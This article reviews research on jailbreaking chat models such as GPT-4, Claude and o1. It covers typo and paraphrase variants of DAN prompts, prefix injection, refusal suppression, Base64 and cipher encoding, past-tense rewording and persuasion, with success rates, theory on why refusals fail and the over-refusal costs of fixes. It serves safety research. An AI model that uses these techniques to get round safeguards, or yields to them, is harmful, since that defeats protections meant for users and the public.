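Outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison of versions. OpenAI shut off the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 on 13 September 2024, according to the thread *Deprecation notice* on its developer forum. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gave a shutdown date of 26 March 2026 for the GPT-4 version that Shen and colleagues tested.

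### Getting old prompts past the block

Shen and colleagues next tested whether the safeguard blocked jailbreak prompts in general or only particular texts. They altered the 55 prompts in ways that mostly preserved the meaning and tried them again on the November version. In one test they machine-translated the prompts into Chinese and back. In two others they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them, which it refused to do less than 1% of the time. They also inserted random typos.

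| Change to the prompts | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5, first instruction | 0.376 | 0.687 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5, second instruction | 0.359 | 0.714 |
| Typos in 1% of words | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| Typos in 5% of words | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 0.279 | 0.857 |

Misspelling one word in a hundred more than doubled the average score. With typos in a tenth of its words, the best prompt reached 0.857. An attacker needed no understanding of language models to do this and, on average, had to try fewer than ten altered versions of a prompt to beat its original score. The best prompts took four or fewer.

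The safeguard still had some effect, since none of the changes brought the average above 0.388, compared with 0.671 in June. Adding more typos did not always help, presumably because a badly garbled prompt also stops working as a jailbreak. But someone whose old prompt was refused had a good chance of getting it to work by editing it for a few minutes.

Making such a block much broader would be difficult. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreak prompts were close to ordinary ones that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A safeguard that caught every variant of DAN might also cause over-refusal, such as blocking a request to play a wizard.

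A filter on the replies avoids this problem because it doesn't need to recognise the prompt. Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation filter on replies from the March version of GPT-3.5. It lowered the average success rate by only 0.091, though it cut the rate of the most successful prompt from 0.994 to 0.563. Two filters from other developers had even less effect.

With the best jailbreak prompt, the filter stopped most of the answers to health questions but less than a third of the answers about illegal activity. When the researchers asked the same health questions without a jailbreak prompt, the filter flagged none of the answers. Some of the most effective prompts told the model to swear in every sentence, so the filter was probably reacting to the abusive language rather than the medical advice.

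### How much skill a new prompt took

Blocking known prompts would still be a decent defence if new ones were hard to write. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested this by asking 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to jailbreak GPT-3.5. The researchers classed the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower out of 10 as novices, and the rest as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

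The researchers asked every participant to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples, to avoid giving people ideas. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card.

Of the 46 novices, 39 started by simply asking GPT-3.5 for the story, as did 11 of the experts. The model refused every time. Many novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these also failed.

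After that, most experts imitated prompts they already knew, sometimes down to the name DAN. The novices' ideas were more varied, perhaps because they had no well-known prompts in mind. Several told the model that the fake story would protect someone, for instance by helping people recognise fake news. Yu and colleagues had not seen this pattern in the 448 existing jailbreak prompts they collected, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed story.

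Experts got detailed answers more often than novices and succeeded in more ways, and some novices never got past a refusal. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), but with 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The researchers also tested which parts of one strong prompt mattered. Renaming the fictional AI made little difference. Removing either the description of it as immoral or the demand that it never refuse cut the success rate by almost half. A novice could think of either element without having read any jailbreak prompts. Data from real conversations are consistent with this. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared specialised jailbreak communities with general-purpose chat platforms and found mostly negligible or small differences in conversation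 complexity.

The user study supports only limited conclusions. Participants rated their own expertise, few of them at 8 or above, and almost two thirds were 25 or younger. More importantly, fake news was easy to elicit. When Yu and colleagues ran existing jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, requests for misinformation got past refusals more often than any other kind, and roughly twice as often as requests for hate speech. Many beginners in the study could get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5, but they might have succeeded much less often with requests the model refused more firmly.

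Automated rewriting could largely make up for a lack of skill in writing jailbreak prompts. Yu and colleagues collected 766 failed attempts by study participants and had one language model rewrite each prompt repeatedly, while another rated how harmful GPT-3.5's replies were. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the 766 prompts produced a fake news story.

Shared prompts have become much less reliable since then. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study that collected jailbreaks from online communities and tried them on newer models, reports success rates of 2.8% for jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. More new jailbreaks still appeared first on Discord (43%) than anywhere else, and the researchers warn that developers who watch only public collections see an attack after its users have refined it.

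## Why rewording worked: conflicting goals and gaps in training

By the summer of 2023 people had jailbroken chat models with role play, baby talk, threats and invented test modes, and it wasn't obvious what these methods had in common. In July, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why they worked. One is competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions and continue text fluently can outweigh its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where a model can handle kinds of input that its refusal training never covered. Either can be enough to get an answer about hotwiring a car, and the most effective jailbreaks used both.

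### Competing objectives

In the RLHF objective, only the reward term teaches the model new behavior, including refusals. The drift penalty and InstructGPT's pretraining term keep the model's output close to what it would have written without RLHF. Wei and colleagues argue that the training therefore always trades safety off against other goals.

If we leave out the pretraining term, the trade-off has an exact form. Take a prompt $x$ and two possible replies, an answer $a$ and a refusal $b$. In a model that perfectly maximises the reward minus the drift penalty, the odds of answering rather than refusing are

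$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^{\rm SFT}(a\mid x)}{\pi^{\rm SFT}(b\mid x)}\times e^{\,(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

The first factor is the odds before RLHF, and the second is the effect of the reward. Suppose the earlier model was equally likely to explain hotwiring or refuse, the refusal scores 5 points higher, and $\beta$ is 1. The second factor is then about 1/148, so the trained model answers about once in 150 tries.

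If a user adds wording that would have made the earlier model 1,000 times more likely to answer than to refuse, and the scores stay the same, the odds become about 7 to 1 in favour of answering. The reward favours refusing as strongly as before, but the earlier model's odds of answering now outweigh it. These numbers are invented, and a real model only approximates this optimum, particularly on prompts unlike those in its training.

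Wei and colleagues built two simple jailbreaks on this idea. In the first, which they call prefix injection, the user asks the model to start its reply with a particular agreeable sentence. The model writes it because the request is harmless and training discourages refusing harmless instructions. It then has to continue a reply that opens by agreeing to help. In ordinary writing, refusals very rarely follow such an opening, so the most likely continuation is an answer.

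The second technique, refusal suppression, gives the model rules about how to write, such as a ban on apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals. Following these rules makes the usual refusal openings less likely, so the model probably starts answering instead. Once it has started, it tends to continue, because fluent text seldom reverses itself halfway through.

This also explains much of DAN's success. The prompt gave ChatGPT many instructions for playing the character and asked it to label the reply with DAN's name. Banning long words could have a similar effect, because the model wrote its refusals in a professional style that needed them.

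### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers a much larger and more varied body of text than refusal training does. A model therefore learns to handle many kinds of input that its refusal training never covered.

The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 in pretraining to follow instructions written in it, but OpenAI's contractors had probably never ranked replies to a Base64 question about hotwiring. In the formula above, the second factor lowers the odds of answering only if refusals have earned higher scores on that sort of prompt. If RLHF never included such prompts, and the model did not extend its refusals from plain English to Base64, the odds of answering stay near where they were before that training.

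Safety training did partly carry over to Base64. GPT-4 refused about two thirds of harmful requests when both the request and the reply were encoded, and far more when only one of them was. In one test with an encoded request and a plain reply, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded question, which was about money laundering, and then refused to answer it. Wei and colleagues infer that the text a model has already written helps trigger a refusal. A decoded question in plain English looks like the prompts the model learned to refuse, and an encoded reply keeps that plain text out of the conversation.

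Many other changes to a request can take it outside what refusal training covered. Users can swap letters for similar-looking digits (which had also worked on Bard), split a sensitive word into pieces, translate the request, or bury it among unrelated tasks. They can also ask for the reply in a data format or as an article from a particular website. Gaps in training are probably part of the reason that raps and baby talk worked in ChatGPT's first week, and that putting requests into the past tense worked when researchers tested it later.

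### Thirty methods on three models

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 ways of phrasing a request, including the plain version, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in April and May 2023. They started with 32 harmful requests. Sixteen were the full set of harmful examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its report on the model, and the other 16 came from Anthropic's red teaming, including one about hotwiring a car. The developers had used examples like these to guide their safety training, so the models should have been well prepared for them.

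The researchers also applied every method to a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". This helped to show whether a model had refused a prompt or failed to understand it. They turned off the randomness in the models' replies and labelled all 2,970 replies by hand. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered under some of the methods.

| What the user added | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
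|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| An agreeable opening | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| A neutral opening | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| A ban on usual refusal phrases | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The same rules, inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base64 for request and reply | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Base64 for the request only | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base64 for the reply only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
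| Requests for harmless poems | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| The amoral adviser role | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Opening, ban and Base64 together | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Those three plus style rules and a website article | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Any of 28 methods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The neutral opening and the inverted rules are the most informative rows, because they keep the form of a jailbreak but remove the part that is supposed to make it work. The neutral opening worked on two requests and the enthusiastic one on seven, which suggests that not just any odd instruction could distract GPT-4 from refusing, though the gap could be partly luck. The ban on refusal phrases got eight answers and its inverted version got none, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

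GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern in both comparisons. Claude v1.3 never answered after an agreeable opening alone, so for that model only the comparison with inverted rules supports the theory.

For the poems row, the user asked for several harmless poems, on subjects such as rabbits, and wanted the harmful request answered in prose alongside them. The score of 0.12 therefore measures how well unrelated tasks and a change of style distract a model, not how often GPT-4 would have explained hotwiring in verse.

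The strongest combination of techniques got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, though none of those techniques got it to answer more than 38% on its own. Wei and colleagues think combinations may be the hardest jailbreaks to defend against, because there are so many of them. Ten techniques that a user can include or leave out make more than a thousand combinations.

The last row shows what the paper calls an "adaptive" attack. The researchers counted a request as answered if at least one of 28 methods worked on it. Despite the name, the attacker did not learn from each refusal. The 28 methods exclude the plain request and a method that changed the system prompt, which an ordinary user could not do. The 100% scores therefore describe someone willing to paste a question into 28 different prompts.

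To check that their methods did not work only on these 32 requests, the researchers tried three of the methods on 317 more, which GPT-4 had written. They did not look at the new requests until they had collected the replies, and they kept only those that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of the new requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. At least one of the three methods worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Turning the randomness back on made little difference, and the strongest combination still averaged 84% on GPT-4 over five tries at each of the original 32 requests.

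These scores measure whether a model gave an on-topic answer, and Wei and colleagues had only an impression that the answers were often informative and accurate. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 jailbreak methods, including some from *Jailbroken*, and graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Most methods scored much lower than in the papers that introduced them. Some of the drop may be due to newer models, since the tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

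But the rewording itself also made answers worse. To test this without refusals affecting the result, Souly and colleagues used the same methods to put harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and ordinary exam questions to GPT-4o. In both cases, the methods that best avoided refusals tended to lower answer quality. So the 94% is a good measure of how often GPT-4's refusals failed, which is what the theory is about, but it probably overstates how often an attacker would have got useful help.

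### What targeted training did for Claude

Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role play. Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests with each of four popular role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat. Claude refused every request with three of the prompts and answered 3 of the 32 with the fourth, which also asked for a rant. The paper's text gives zero answers for all four prompts, but its detailed results include those three. GPT-4 answered between half and three quarters of the requests with three of the same four prompts.

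With two of the four prompts, this protection also made Claude refuse the harmless question about the unicorn. GPT-3.5 later showed the same kind of over-refusal when it would not add 1 and 1 inside a blocked jailbreak prompt. With a third prompt, though, Claude refused all 32 harmful requests and still answered the unicorn question correctly, so targeted training can sometimes block harmful requests without blocking harmless ones.

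Claude's training against role play did much less against other methods. Claude answered 47% of the requests when they were hidden among unrelated tasks, and 59% when the sensitive words were split into pieces. GPT-4 answered only 34% of the requests with split words, so Claude was weaker against that method despite being far better at resisting role play. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern, in which training on one kind of jailbreak protects against that kind but may not protect much against others.

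### Whether bigger models would help

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone, meaning larger models and more data, won't fix either problem. A larger model with the same training objective has the same trade-off between refusing and its other goals. It can also interpret more kinds of input, and refusal training has to cover each of them.

Their evidence comes from comparing GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered almost no Base64 requests because it couldn't read Base64. Its replies were mostly unclear rather than refusals, and it failed the unicorn question too. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered a third of the harmful requests, so its greater ability had created a weakness that the smaller model didn't have.

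By contrast, all four role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and the success rate of one fell from 66% to zero. GPT-4 had also received more safety training, and OpenAI said GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Because the two models are closed and differ in several ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that a more capable model can be safer against some jailbreaks and more vulnerable to others.

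Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested size more directly. They trained models from the same family on simple classification tasks, then attacked them by adding strings of text to the input. The models had between 7.6 million and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than a fifth of the time. On spam, however, making the model 50 times larger made it easier to fool, so size alone was an unreliable defence.

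However, size did help when the researchers combined it with training against attacks, since larger models needed fewer examples. They also found that in a family of chat models that had already been through safety training, the larger ones consistently resisted jailbreaks better. This is a reason to doubt that models must become steadily harder to protect as they grow, though it doesn't contradict the argument about scale alone. The attacks also differ from those that ChatGPT users tried, because an algorithm picks the added text, which need not make sense.

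Studies that compare finished models from different developers have found no consistent relationship between size and resistance to jailbreaks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, a 2025 study of small models, found almost no correlation between size and average attack success rate (+0.11). For attacks written as meaningful text, the correlation was around +0.5, perhaps because larger models understood them better. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64, meaning larger models tended to resist better, but with only seven models this could easily be chance.

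The prediction that better models would be able to read more ciphers has come true. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and suggested that GPT-5 might. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

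Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score on tests of biology and other science when jailbroken, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with the most thinking time. The loss of quality that Souly and colleagues found in 2024 therefore offers much less protection now. Zhu and colleagues measured how well the models answered, not how often they refused, so their results don't show that refusal training has fallen further behind.

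### Filters that understand less than the model

A moderation filter that can't decode Base64 will also miss a harmful request or answer written in it. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model needs safety mechanisms about as sophisticated as the model itself, which they call safety-capability parity. Human reviewers may also be unable to judge an encoded conversation without help.

Models can also help an attacker find the gap. In one method, the researchers had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive words in a request, then split those words up. In another, they asked a model to disguise a request in a way the model would still understand. Claude came up with Base64 by itself, and GPT-4 produced Spanish with some letters replaced by symbols.

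Ball, Gluch and colleagues later proved a version of this claim mathematically in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises it as an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, the filter therefore can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

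Ball and colleagues prove that some model exists for which no fast filter works, but they concede that the one they construct behaves in a contrived way. Nobody has shown that ordinary chat models solve time-lock puzzles during a conversation. Base64 is a much weaker version of the same trick, and a developer can counter it by decoding the text before filtering it.

A filter can also check the reply instead of the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even for a filter with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is difficult to recognise. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Instructions for hotwiring a car are easy to recognise once they are in readable form, so the result has little bearing on requests like that.

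A somewhat weaker filter can still be useful. When Zhu and colleagues tested harmful biology prompts against Anthropic's current filter, it blocked nearly all prompts from most of the 28 jailbreaks. Some complicated ciphers got between 52% and 92% of prompts past it, but they also reduced the model's performance by about a third.

### A statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Because GPT-4 and Claude are closed models, Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly. They could not check whether the refusal training had included any Base64, or retrain GPT-4 with a different objective to see whether the jailbreaks stopped working. They asked for tests on open models and left jailbreaks that take several messages, such as Gaumond's, to later research. Their two categories are also loose enough to fit almost any jailbreak after it has succeeded. The comparisons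 with altered prompts are more convincing because their results could have contradicted the explanation.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) tried to make the argument more rigorous. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know, and a query, which is the wording around it. In their model, an attacker can change only the query. For example, "how to hotwire a car" stays the same, while the film scene or plea for help around it can vary.

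Their argument assumes that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, and that the query only changes how likely they are. It also assumes that safety training makes harmful replies less likely without eliminating them, and that the attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to some distance $\epsilon$ by trying different queries.

A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful replies reaches a threshold $p$. The threshold can be small, because someone who needs only one answer can keep asking, and will wait about $1/p$ tries for it. Su and colleagues prove that the attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

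$$1-\gamma_s\,\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big),\qquad a_\epsilon\approx\frac{|E_h|-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}+\sqrt{n-1}\;\epsilon$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible replies, $|E_h|$ is the number of harmful ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as $a_\epsilon$ grows. The number $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly safety training has concentrated the model's behaviour in a region so safe that the attacker can't shift the behaviour out of it.

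When a concept has many possible replies, even a little influence over the wording can greatly raise the guaranteed chance of a jailbreak. Suppose there are 1,001 possible replies, five of them harmful, $p$ is 1% and $\gamma_s$ is 1. If the attacker can't shift the probabilities, the formula guarantees only about a 3% chance of a jailbreak. If the attacker can shift them by 0.1, the guarantee rises to about 90%.

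The theorem's name, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", overstates the result. If $\gamma_s$ is 10 instead of 1, the guarantee in the same example falls below zero, so it no longer assures the attacker of anything. Good refusal training would produce a high $\gamma_s$. The theorem therefore shows that jailbreaks are likely when training has not made a model extremely safe, and leaves open whether better training could do so.

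Su and colleagues also used their framework to suggest a repair. They trace the problem to the drift penalty, which ties the new model to an earlier one that still gives harmful answers. In the formula for the odds, RLHF can multiply the old probability of an answer by a very small number but never by zero. Their repair changes the penalty only for harmful prompts, so that it compares the new model's answers with the earlier model's answers to a safer version of the prompt. They made the safer version by adding a sentence about following ethical standards to the start of the prompt.

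They tested this on an open model, using a simpler relative of RLHF that has no separate reward model. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 requests from another collection. The model's helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. This kind of experiment was impossible on GPT-4. The results support the idea that the drift penalty makes jailbreaks easier, but they leave most of the successful attacks unexplained. A better substitute for the harmful prompt might have helped more.

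A 2026 paper, *Escaping Alignment*, studies the same probabilities more empirically. It describes each harmful request by how firmly a model refuses it and by how much random changes to the text weaken that refusal. These quantities varied widely among the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, but followed the same types of distribution in all of them. An average attack success rate can therefore hide the difference between requests that a model refuses almost every time and requests that it answers after only a few random changes.

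### Whether models need to weigh their goals

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière accepts that many jailbreaks exploit conflicting goals, but he thinks they work because models have only learned dispositions to respond in certain ways. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an attacker sets one of these norms against another. Con artists do much the same to people, but he thinks people are generally better at resisting because they can stop and think about which norm matters more in the situation. He argues that newer models that reason before answering still have this weakness.

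The two accounts suggest different remedies. Wei and colleagues think developers may have to stop leaving safety until after pretraining, for instance by including human values in pretraining. If Millière is right, a model also needs some general ability to recognise and resolve conflicts between norms.

His account fits role play and false excuses well, because they give the model an apparent reason to help, but it fits encoded text less well. A hotwiring question in Base64 contains no excuse, and a person who could read it would have no more reason to answer than if it were in plain text.

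## The past-tense test of refusal training

Putting a harmful question in the past tense changes it from how to do something to how people did it, without adding an excuse or hiding the request in code. Someone who wants to hotwire a car can use either answer. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that this change alone often got past a model's refusals. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 1% of harmful requests when asked directly and 88% when the researchers tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each.

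Putting a request in the past tense is the cleanest test of how brittle refusals were, because it adds very little to the prompt. A role-play prompt can add a character, a threat and a page of rules, which makes it hard to tell which part worked.

### One hundred requests in another tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past, sent the question to the model under test, and had GPT-4 judge the reply. They made up to 20 attempts per request, each with a new rewording, and counted a success if any reply was harmful. They then repeated the experiment in the future tense.

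| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 tries | Future tense, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B (Meta) | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B (Google) | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini (Microsoft) | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1% | 88% | 61% |
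| R2D2 (HarmBench researchers) | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Two other judges put GPT-4o's past-tense rate lower, at 65% and 73%, still a very large increase. Llama-3 8B did best, but it had help from a system prompt telling it to avoid harmful content, while the other models had only their default prompts.

R2D2 did worst, even though its developers had trained it to resist a different kind of jailbreak, in which an algorithm adds a string of odd-looking text to the request. GPT-4o had also become good at resisting those strings. In the same tests, strings developed on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Rewording requests in the past tense succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o, as scored by the same judge.

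Besides changing the tense, the rewriting turned instructions into questions and sometimes added a time period. It could also change what the user was asking for. For example, a request to write a harmful post might become a question about how people used to spread such messages.

The future-tense questions also went through a rewriter and got the same number of tries, so comparing them with the past-tense questions helps isolate the effect of the past tense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 53% of requests in the past tense and 5% in the future tense, so the past tense must have mattered a great deal for that model. For Gemma-2 and R2D2, the gap was small, and most of the effect may have come from asking about any time other than the present.

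Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two explanations for the gap, and both could be true. The fine-tuning data may have contained more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, which would have taught models to refuse those. Or models may treat questions about the past as more benign because they resemble questions about history.

For most models, the method worked on nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that show they are harmful in any tense. It also struggled with very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. A recipe written in the past tense can still be followed, but asking how people wrote such poems may only produce a description of them.

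### What twenty tries add

Counting any success in 20 tries gives the attacker a large advantage. On the first try, the past tense succeeded for 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The paper compares this with the 1% for direct requests, which is fairer than comparing 1% with 88%, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 20 tries.

If every request had a 57% chance of success on every try, and the tries were independent, the chance that a request would survive all 20 would be

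$$(1-0.57)^{20}\approx 0.00000005$$

or about one in 21 million. GPT-4o should then have answered all 100 requests, but 12 survived. The chance of success must therefore have varied a lot between requests, and GPT-4o resisted some of them persistently.

Some requests probably fell between impossible and easy, with GPT-4o answering them perhaps one time in five or ten. If those 12 had no chance of succeeding and the other 88 were all equally easy, each of the 88 would have needed a 65% chance per try to produce 57 successes on the first. GPT-4o would then have answered practically all of them by the fifth try, but in the experiment success rates often levelled off only after about ten.

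More tries might have worked on the 12 remaining requests. If each try has a 1% chance of working, there is an 82% chance that 20 tries will all fail, but only a 37% chance that 100 will. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion made up to 100 tries on each of the 50 requests in a separate set, GPT-4o answered all 50.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counted one refusal in 50 as an answer, then a model that refused 20 times in a row would still appear to have failed about a third of the time. The future-tense result for Claude suggests that GPT-4 was a more reliable judge than this. Even if all the failures in Claude's 5% were judging errors, GPT-4 would have been wrong about only one reply in 400.

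### Training a model on the past tense

If the problem was a gap in the training examples, adding the missing examples should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the harmful requests with short refusals, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They also mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

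Every version of the experiment used the same number of refusals, but the number of ordinary conversations varied from about 900 to about 19,000.

| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The over-refusal column shows how often the model refused 100 harmless requests on similar subjects to the harmful ones. The 5% mix stopped every jailbreak in the test, but the model then refused more than a fifth of these harmless requests. The 2% mix looks like the better bargain. It left GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly harder to jailbreak than Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests. (With only 50 test requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.)

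The test requests were new to the model, so it had learned to refuse a kind of wording and had not just memorised 50 subjects. It needed only a few hundred examples to learn this. The result fits mismatched generalization well, because GPT-3.5 Turbo could evidently recognise harmful requests in the past tense once its training covered them.

But the same rewriting method produced both the training and test questions, and the researchers did not test whether the extra training helped against other rewordings, such as verse. They also did not separately measure refusals of harmless questions about the past, such as a history student asking how smugglers operated in the 1920s. These seem to be the harmless questions that the extra training is most likely to make a model refuse. The extra examples would probably have helped whichever of the two explanations was right, so the improvement doesn't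 show why the gap existed.

The gap is strange because refusal training carries over to other languages fairly well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the gap exists because a model represents an idea similarly in different languages but has to represent the past and the present differently.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) provides some indirect support for this. It examined 13 cases where a model refused a statement but did not refuse when the same statement was turned into a question and then affirmed. The two versions remained different inside the network, and when the researchers intervened on that difference, the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. The cases involved questions rather than tenses, and the researchers had selected them because the model treated the two versions differently, but they show that prompts with much the same meaning can differ inside the network in a way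 that affects refusal.

### Models that reason before answering

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had trained this reasoning on its usage policies and reported large improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests. Rewording harmful requests in the past tense still worked for 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, with up to 20 tries per request and GPT-4 judging success.

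Andriushchenko and Flammarion warn that many of these replies would have been of little use to an attacker. A model might explain in general terms how to write a certain kind of article without writing one, or leave out the details of a recipe. With another judge, Llama-3 70B, only 50% of requests counted as successes for each model. The researchers concluded that reasoning had made the answers less informative without making the models refuse much more often.

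In successful jailbreaks, summaries of o1's reasoning typically included remarks that the request might be harmful and then that it was about history, before the model went on to answer. This supports the idea, at least for o1, that the models treated the past as more benign.

A moderation filter also screened requests to these models, even requests from developers. It blocked an average of 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones, so the past tense helped requests get past the filter as well as the model. Direct requests succeeded only 2% and 3% of the time partly because of the filter.

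### Later tests of tense

Putting a harmful request in the past tense still made unsafe replies more likely in late 2025. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests based on West African settings and put them into different tenses, in English and in Hausa, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours. They sent each version once to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across the three models, 60% of replies to present-tense requests were unsafe, compared with 84% for the past tense and 43% for the future.

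These results call for caution because the rate was already high for plain requests. The subjects included cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters, which the models often discussed without any rewording. A question about how students cheated five years ago may also deserve an answer. The clearest result is for GPT-5.1 in English, where the unsafe share rose from 38% in the present tense to 83% in the past. It was 37% in the future tense, so moving the question to a different time was not enough on its own to raise it.

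Results in Hausa only partly support the claim that refusals carry over between languages. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 70% of present-tense requests in Hausa, far more than in English, while Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better in Hausa than in English.

Rewording requests in the past tense has since become a standard method for testing models. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) included it among ten methods tried on 630 questions about crime. The newest models tested, o1 and o3-mini, resisted best overall among the GPT models but still gave very harmful answers when another model kept rewriting the question. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that past-tense wording also helped to get prohibited pictures out of recent image generators.

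The latest published past-tense results for chat models are for the three that Said and Sani tested. All three companies have since released newer models, and how those respond to the past tense is an open question.

### Persuasion

A user can also keep the request in the present tense and argue for it. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to logic, authority or emotion. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using any of these techniques, then tested it on 50 requests. The rewritten requests succeeded 92% of the time against Llama-2, 94% against GPT-3.5 and 92% against GPT-4, counting only answers to which the judge gave the highest harmfulness rating.

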